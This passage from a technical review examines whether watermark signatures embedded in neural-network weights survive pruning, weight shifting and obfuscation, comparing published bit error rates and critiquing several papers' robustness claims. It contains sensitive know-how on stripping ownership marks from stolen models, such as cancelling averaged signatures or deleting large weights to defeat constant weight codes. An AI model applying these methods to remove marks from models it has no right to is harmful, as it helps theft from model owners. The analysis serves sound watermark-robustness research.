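| 80% | 0 | 476% | 40% | 335% | 17% |
| 90% | 0 | 763% | 10% | 372% | 10% |

The result for VGG16 at 50% sparsity is the most useful. The pruned network was still nearly as accurate as the original, so a thief might well have used it, and the owner could read every bit of the signature. At 80% and 90%, the signatures also survived, but the networks were too inaccurate for anyone to want them.

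MPAI also tested a method that has no bits to decode. The owner records the values of 512 weights at secret positions and later measures their correlation with the values at the same positions in the suspect network. At 90% pruning, the correlation in VGG16 was still 0.998 or higher. If the 512 weights were normally distributed and pruning had deleted the smallest 90% of them, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.66, so most of them must have escaped pruning. In ResNet8, the correlation fell to between 0.65 and 0.96, depending on when in training the owner had inserted the mark.

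MPAI gives a correlation of 0.018 as the detection threshold at the 5% significance level, which seems too low. For 512 independent values, the threshold should be about 0.07, and roughly a third of unrelated networks would exceed 0.018 by chance. This does not affect the pruning results, since every correlation was far above both values.

### Comparing the published tests

The table below lists the main tests that report bit errors. "Tolerated" means the source gives a limit up to which the signature survived, but no exact BER. Accuracy before pruning is in brackets.

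| Test | Bits | Weights zeroed | Retrained | Sparsity | BER | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 | Smallest, marked layer | No | 65% | 0% | Not reported |
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 | Smallest, marked layer | No | 80% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Li, Tondi and Barni, single threshold | 256 | Random, marked layer | No | 50% | 0% | 89.1% (91.6%) |
| Li, Tondi and Barni, single threshold | 256 | Random, marked layer | No | 70% | 0% | 78.9% (91.6%) |
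| Li, Tondi and Barni, dither modulation | 256 | Random, marked layer | No | 70% | 6.6% | 74.1% (91.8%) |
| Yao and colleagues, with pooling | 256 | Random, marked layer | No | 40% | 0% | 69.9% (76.3%) |
| Yao and colleagues, with pooling | 256 | Random, marked layer | No | 80% | 0.8% | 9.9% (76.3%) |
| Wang and Kerschbaum, digits | 256 | Smallest, whole network | No | 99% | Tolerated | Curve only (97.8%) |
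| Wang and Kerschbaum, reviews | 256 | Smallest, whole network | No | 95% | About 20% | About 40% (83.3%) |
| Rouhani and colleagues, digits | 4 | Smallest, each layer | Yes | 90% | Tolerated | Curve only (98.1%) |
| Rouhani and colleagues, small network | 4 | Smallest, each layer | Yes | 99% | Tolerated | Curve only (80.7%) |
| *LineageMark* | 4 × 32 | Random | No | 60% | 4.7% | Not reported |
| MPAI, VGG16 | Not listed | Smallest, whole network | No | 50% | 0% | About 88% (90%) |
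| MPAI, ResNet8 | Not listed | Smallest, whole network | No | 50% | 0% | About 67% (81%) |
| MPAI, VGG16 | Not listed | Smallest, whole network | No | 90% | 0% | About 10% (90%) |

The result for the four-bit DeepSigns signature at 99% sparsity could easily be luck, while an error-free reading of the 256-bit linear key at 65% could not. Ranking these tests by sparsity would still put the DeepSigns result near the top and the linear key near the bottom.

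We can adjust for some of the other differences. If the weights are normally distributed, zeroing 50% at random removes about as much of the squared norm as zeroing the smallest 88%. The random 50% test by Li, Tondi and Barni was therefore harsher on the marked layer than the 80% test by Uchida and colleagues. However, the two signatures had different safety margins. We also can't make this conversion for the whole-network tests, because the marked layer's sparsity is unknown.

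The two MPAI tests at 50% sparsity used the same scheme and pruning method, and both gave a BER of zero. Before rounding, VGG16 lost about one percentage point of accuracy and ResNet8 lost about 14. Pruning to the same sparsity can therefore be a realistic attack on one network but damage another, even when the BER is the same.

Only two of the rows with an accuracy figure stay within the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues: the single-threshold test by Li, Tondi and Barni and the VGG16 test, both at 50% sparsity. The signature was intact in both. Every row above 50% sparsity either exceeds the limit or has no accuracy figure that would show whether it does. The published numbers are therefore much stronger evidence that signatures survive moderate sparsity than that they survive the headline figures of 90% or 99%. Retraining might make some of the more heavily pruned networks useful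 again, but only the DeepSigns tests in the table included it.

A BER measured at low sparsity can be just as uninformative. In the survey by Li and colleagues, pruning removed only 10% or 20% of the marked layer's weights at random, yet the survey concludes that the results "prove the good robustness" of the linear key. The squared-norm estimate predicts a BER of zero for such a mild attack, so the conclusion needs the harsher tests to support it.

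Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, a master's thesis mainly about another kind of watermark, also reverses the DeepSigns result, citing it as evidence that pruning has proved "effective in watermark removal". Rouhani and colleagues had concluded that pruning could not remove their signature while keeping accuracy comparable to the original network's. Shetty comes closer to that conclusion in the next sentence, noting that complete removal takes heavy pruning and often badly degrades the model.

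## Pruning adapted to where the signature lies

Most published bit error rates come from ordinary compression of a marked network. A thief who suspects a signature has no reason to prune so evenly, and how much more effectively they could attack it depends on what they know.

| Attacker knows | What pruning could gain | Published pruning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Damage only as a side effect of compression | Whole-network tests by Wang and Kerschbaum, Lukas and colleagues and MPAI |
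| The scheme | A choice of deletions that hurts this kind of extractor most | Liu and colleagues, who removed little-used experts |
| The marked layer | All the deletions, and all the accuracy loss, in one layer | Uchida and colleagues; Li, Tondi and Barni; Yao and colleagues |
| The key | Deletions chosen for their effect on particular bits | None found |

Researchers often assume that the attacker knows where the signature is when they test another attack, but not when they test pruning. Wang and Kerschbaum assumed the attacker knew the marked layer when they tested overwriting, but their magnitude pruning covered the whole network. *PathMark* (2026), which marks the paths that tokens take through a mixture-of-experts model, tests overwriting by an attacker who knows the marked layers, but its pruning test selects neurons only by low activation. About 90% of the mark survived when 25% of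 the neurons were removed.

An attacker who knows nothing about the scheme can still disrupt detection without pruning. *DeepEclipse* (2024) obfuscated the weights and reduced detection of several white-box signatures to chance level, with no training data and little change in accuracy. But obfuscation, unlike pruning, may leave the signature in the network. After a different obfuscation attack, Jiang and colleagues raised the share of Greedy Residuals bits read correctly from 46–59% to 100%.

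### Detecting a signature and locating it

An attacker must find the marked layer before concentrating pruning on it. The best evidence on this comes from Wang and Kerschbaum, who tested whether a classifier could recognise marked weights. For each of three schemes (the linear key of Uchida and colleagues, DeepSigns and RIGA), they trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks with the same design and training data. They then trained the classifier on these networks and tested it on 100 new ones of each kind.

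The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for all three schemes. DeepSigns changed the weights least and was the hardest to detect, but it still left patterns that the classifier found.

Wang and Kerschbaum then added a hiding step. While the owner trains the marked network, a second network learns to distinguish the marked network's weights from those of unmarked networks, and training penalizes the marked network when the second one succeeds. With hiding, the classifier's accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The step worked for all three schemes. However, it trains the weights to evade a detector much like the one in the test, so a different kind of detector might do better.

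These results concern detection only. The attacker in the test knew which layer to check, the network's exact design and the training data, and only had to decide whether that layer carried a signature. To locate a signature, they would have to repeat the test on every layer. Suppose a network has 50 layers and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each. It would probably flag the marked layer and two or three unmarked ones, few enough to prune them all. At 60% accuracy, it would flag about 20 unmarked layers and miss the marked one 40% of the time.

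Training the classifier also takes a lot of data and compute, because it needs examples of marked and unmarked weights for every layer that might hold the signature. An attacker who can train a thousand networks on the owner's data could train their own model instead of stealing one. For some schemes, a simple statistic may be enough. The survey by Li and colleagues reports an earlier finding by Wang and Kerschbaum that the standard deviation of the marked weights grows roughly in line with the signature's length. An attacker can use this standard deviation to detect the signature and estimate its length.

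Finding the marked weights within a layer is even harder. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) compares marked and unmarked weights in the same layer. In one traffic-sign classifier, their variances were 0.000688 and 0.000687. The Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how different two distributions are, was between 0.018 and 0.090 across three settings. If those figures use natural logarithms, seeing a marked weight's value gives only a 2% to 9% increase, on average, in the odds that it is marked.

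Visual comparisons are weaker evidence that a signature is hard to detect. Yao and colleagues show that the weight distributions of NeuralMark networks and unmarked ones look nearly identical, and conclude that an attacker would struggle to detect the signature. But DeepSigns also changed the weight distribution little, and a trained classifier still detected its signature.

Riaño and colleagues tested whether an attacker could locate the signature in MeMark, their scheme for spiking networks. The attacker knew the method but not the key, and looked for neurons whose internal values were unusually stable, far from the firing threshold or easy to move. This did not reliably identify the marked neurons. The attacker then pushed every neuron's value towards its threshold. This weakened the signature without the attacker having to know which neurons were marked.

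### The case for a dense key

Even an attacker who finds the marked layer may have no small set of weights to prune, because under a dense random key every bit of the signature depends on every average in the layer. Signatures that the owner reads from a network's answers to secret inputs can be more concentrated. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) describes attacks that switch off a sparse set of suspect neurons and substantially weaken the mark without severely affecting the network.

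The calculation used for lost input channels gives a rough idea of the difference. Here the signature has 256 bits embedded in 576 averages, which are assumed to be normally distributed and no larger than the signature requires. The attacker deletes whole averages, starting with the largest. Deleting the largest 5% would leave about 9 bits wrong. The attacker would have to delete more than a third of the averages to leave 80 bits wrong, which is the most an owner could accept while keeping the chance of a false match below one in a billion.

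The key would make it much easier to flip one chosen bit. The attacker could look up which averages contribute most to that bit's score, and deleting about seven of the 576 would typically be enough. But those deletions would raise the scores of some of the other 255 bits and lower others, so destroying the whole signature would take many more. An attacker with the key would have little reason to prune anyway, since they could retrain the network towards a different string. Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers don't know the keys that select the marked weights.

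*WaterMAS* states the general assumption behind dense keys: because training spreads the signature over the whole layer, the owner should be able to read it after any modification that does not severely harm the network. If that were true, an attacker would gain very little from knowing which layer holds the signature.

### The case for pruning a single layer

The counterargument is that an attacker who knows which layer holds the signature can prune that layer harder for the same loss of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues allow a successful attack to lower accuracy by up to five percentage points. When the whole network is pruned, most of that loss comes from layers that hold no signature, but this attacker can prune the marked layer alone until it accounts for the full five points. In the original experiment by Uchida and colleagues, the marked layer held only about 3% of the network's convolutional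 weights, so removing all of them would remove fewer weights than pruning the whole network by 5%.

The tests that pruned only the marked layer and reported accuracy favour the owner. In the largest layer tested by Li, Tondi and Barni, the accuracy loss crossed the five-point limit when somewhere between 50% and 60% of the weights were randomly zeroed, but the single-threshold reading had no errors even at 70%. In the test by Yao and colleagues, zeroing 40% of the layer lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points and changed none of NeuralMark's bits. Without pooling, the same pruning left accuracy about 4.5 points below that of the standard marked network, and the signature only just passed.

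All of these figures come from random zeroing without retraining. Deleting the smallest weights should reduce accuracy less at the same sparsity, although it also does less damage to the signature. Uchida and colleagues pruned the marked layer starting with the smallest weights but did not report accuracy.

Retraining could change the result more than the deletion order does, because when only one layer is damaged, the rest of the network is intact and can adapt. In the extreme case, the attacker sets every weight in the marked layer to zero. A linear key then cannot recover the signature, and the only open question is how much accuracy retraining can restore. In a residual network, part of the signal bypasses each block, so a zeroed layer need not cut off everything after it. In a plain network, the attacker would have to fill the layer with new random weights and train those.

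None of the tests covered here of signatures read from the weights included this. The usual reply is that attackers lack the resources. Yao and colleagues assume the attacker has the marked layer and the original training data but limited computing power, arguing that someone with enough computing power could train a new model. Lukas and colleagues consider such limits unrealistic, and report that training their ImageNet classifier from scratch costs about $43 in rented computing time. At that price, data is the scarce resource, and retraining one layer probably takes less of it than training a whole network.

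Language models make the problem easier to see. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a 128-bit signature that records when and where a copy of the weights was made. The owner encodes it with an error-correcting code of 511 bits and spreads these over R randomly chosen weights. Each weight moves by

γ = 6σ/√R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. With a million chosen weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of σ. If every code bit uses all R weights, the shifts add up to 6σ√R, six times the typical size of a random sum. After random pruning of the layer at 80%, about two of the 511 code bits should be wrong, and a code of this size can correct seven. At 90% there should be about 15 wrong, which is too many.

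So the signature is well protected against scattered deletions. But in the experiments it is in a single feed-forward matrix, and engineers sometimes remove whole layers from language models to make them smaller. Removing this layer would also remove the signature, however evenly the owner had spread it within the matrix. The experiments used one layer as a test case, on the assumption that others would behave similarly. If they do, an owner could mark several layers.

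### An attack on the averages

Lukas and colleagues tested attacks adapted to particular schemes, including the linear key. They used a wide residual network with 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used but not its settings, and had a third of the training data. For each pairing of scheme and attack, Lukas and colleagues tried several settings and assumed that the owner and the attacker each chose their best.

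Their weight-pruning attack zeroed randomly chosen weights, taking the same share from every layer, between 10% and 95%. It did not remove the linear-key signature at any setting that met the five-point limit. Fine-pruning, which switched off 80% to 95% of neurons and was followed by some retraining, also failed. However, their version sets neurons' activations to zero, which need not change the marked weights.

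Weight shifting did remove the signature, on both datasets. It exploits the averaging step. The attacker subtracts a multiple of a layer's average filter from every filter in the layer, does the same in all the other convolutional layers, and retrains the network to recover its accuracy. If w_i is an average and λ is the multiple, the average becomes

w'_i = (1 − λ) w_i

before any noise or retraining. Every bit score changes by the same factor, and if λ is greater than 1, every score changes sign. The attacker needs neither the key nor the location of the marked layer.

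This is a direct counterexample to the assumption described in *WaterMAS*. The signature was spread over the whole layer, but so was the attack.

The result is limited partly by the size of the marked layer, which had 432 weights in the CIFAR-10 network and 9,408 in the ImageNet network. In the standard designs, averaging over the filters leaves only 27 values in the first and 147 in the second. If the signatures had 100 bits, like the keys used to set the decision thresholds, the CIFAR-10 layer had far too few averages to hold them reliably. At almost the same ratio of bits to averages, Nagai and colleagues found 28% of bits wrong before any attack. Such a signature would already be fairly close to the removal threshold of about 42%. The ImageNet layer had room for all 100 bits, so its result is more informative.

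The other detail is that Lukas and colleagues count a signature as removed when too few bits match, so a reading with every bit reversed would count as removed. But an unrelated network is just as unlikely to produce the reversed string as the correct one. An owner could therefore commit in advance to accepting either string, which would only double the chance of a false match. Retraining after the shift may leave a less regular pattern than a full reversal, in which case this would not help.

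DeepSigns failed when Lukas and colleagues reordered the neurons in the hidden layers. Reordering only breaks index alignment and deletes nothing, so this result is not evidence that pruning removes DeepSigns signatures.

Weight shifting is more relevant to pruning. Pruning can't move a weight past zero, but it can change the mean of a group of weights. If 64 weights have a slightly positive mean, deleting a few of the large positive ones brings the mean to zero. The attacker can see the signs and sizes of the weights without the key. For normally distributed weights, how much the attacker must prune depends on how large the mean is relative to the spread.

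| Average, as a share of the weights' standard deviation | Weights to delete | Squared norm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 73% |

These figures are estimates. In the first row, the attack would remove about as much of the squared norm as magnitude pruning at 70% sparsity. It would cancel the signature, while magnitude pruning at that level typically leaves it readable. In the second row, the layer would lose most of its squared norm, and the network would probably need heavy retraining. A signature that shifts the averages only slightly is therefore harder to notice, but an attacker can cancel it with less damage to the network.

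The weakness comes from averaging over groups that anyone can identify. In NeuralMark, the key determines which weights enter each group, so an attacker who knows only the layer can't tell which weights are grouped together. Dense schemes can therefore differ in how much they reveal to an attacker who knows how they work.

### Constant weight codes

In *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*, Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021) design a signature specifically to survive pruning. They treat pruning as an erasure channel, a term from communications for a link that loses some symbols in transit. They argue that ordinary erasure codes don't suit this channel because pruning may delete more than half of the symbols, so they make most of the symbols zeros, which survive deletion.

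The owner first converts the signature into a longer codeword that always contains the same small number of ones, α. A secret key selects one weight for each symbol of the codeword. During training, the owner keeps the magnitudes of the weights that stand for ones above a high threshold, T₁, and the magnitudes of those that stand for zeros below a lower threshold, T₀. The signs don't matter. Among the selected weights, the extractor marks the α largest magnitudes as ones and the rest as zeros, then converts the result back into the signature.

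For example, six weights with two ones allow 15 codewords, enough for three bits. If the magnitudes are 0.4, 2.1, 0.3, 0.6, 2.4 and 0.2, the extractor reads 010010. Deleting the four smallest changes nothing, because they already stood for zeros. If the attacker deletes only the 2.4, the two largest are 2.1 and 0.6, and the extractor reads 010100, which stands for a different signature.

With L selected weights, pruning the smallest should cause no errors as long as the pruned share R satisfies

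R < (L − α)/L

A 128-bit signature with 20 ones needs 722 weights, which gives a limit of 97.2%. The owner also has to set T₁ high enough that pruning the whole layer at that rate leaves the ones alone. Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coded DNN Watermark*, give the threshold for normally distributed weights as

T₁ = σ Q⁻¹((1 − R)/2)

where Q⁻¹ converts a tail probability into a number of standard deviations. For this example, T₁ is 2.2σ. The 2021 version left out the division by two, which counts only one tail of the distribution. Its threshold of 1.9σ would have protected the ones only up to about 94.5%.

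Yasui and colleagues embedded 128-bit signatures in classifiers of 17 kinds of flower, built on VGG16 and ResNet50. They used ten signatures and four codes, and set the thresholds for limits of 97.6% and 92.6%. The table gives the share of readings that failed and its range across the four codes.

| Network | Smallest weights zeroed | Failed, no retraining | Failed after five epochs of retraining |
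|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97% | 0% | 0–10% |
| VGG16 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 91% | 0% | 70–90% |
| ResNet50 | 92% | 0% | 60–90% |
| ResNet50 | 93% | 100% | 60–100% |

Without retraining, the design worked exactly as planned up to the limit and failed completely just above it. With retraining, it failed in ResNet50, which contradicts Yasui and colleagues' conclusion that the code guarantees robustness whether or not the attacker retrains the network.

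The guarantee also depends on the smallest weights going first. The code can't correct errors, so losing a single 1 spoils the whole reading. If an attacker deletes weights at random with probability c, all 20 ones survive with probability

(1 − c)²⁰

Half of all readings would fail at a sparsity of 3.4%, and 88% would fail at a sparsity of 10%. The paper lists limits of 60%, 65% and 90% for older methods and ranks this method above them because its limits are higher. Random pruning would reverse the ranking, since a linear key had no errors at 70% in the test by Li, Tondi and Barni.

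An attacker who knows the scheme could delete the largest weights. Yasui and colleagues argue that the marked weights are hard to find, because they are only about 20 of the many weights above T₁, of which the VGG16 layer would have roughly 51,000. But the attacker could delete all 51,000 without telling them apart. This would remove 2.4% of the layer's weights and, with the uniform distribution that the paper assumes, about 7% of its squared norm. The effect on accuracy is unknown, but this is a much smaller change than the 97% pruning that the signature was built to withstand.

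The way the owner writes the codeword may also reveal its location. If a selected weight is on the wrong side of a threshold, the method moves it exactly to the threshold. If training ends with this step, a few hundred weights will each have one of the same two magnitudes, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. Owners could avoid this by moving each weight a random distance past the threshold.

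Greedy Residuals also favours large values, and it was weak under random pruning too. The code is a more extreme case because it relies on a few weights and tolerates no errors. Kuribayashi and colleagues left more sophisticated pruning to future work and suggested error-correcting codes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A literature search up to December 2026 found no test in which an attacker pruned a network to exploit the structure of a signature read from its weights, then retrained the network and reported both its accuracy and the signature's bit error rate. Yao and colleagues came closest for image classifiers by randomly zeroing weights in the marked layer, but their attack uses only the layer's location.

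Among language models, the experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best example of pruning adapted to a scheme. Removing rarely active experts damaged the code read from the router but not the copy in the attention weights. An attacker who knew about both would presumably prune the attention weights too. Other recent tests, such as the 99.9% result for SEAL by Oh and colleagues, deleted the smallest weights first, without using anything the attacker might know about the signature.

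Future tests of adapted pruning will need ordinary pruning as a control. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which studies marks activated by trigger phrases, compares a targeted attack with plain magnitude pruning at 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. The paper argues that if plain pruning works equally well, the targeted attack's success is no evidence of where the mark lies. For signatures read from the weights, the fairest comparison would be between attacks that leave the network equally accurate after retraining, because adapted pruning may delete far fewer weights than ordinary pruning and still do more harm to the network.
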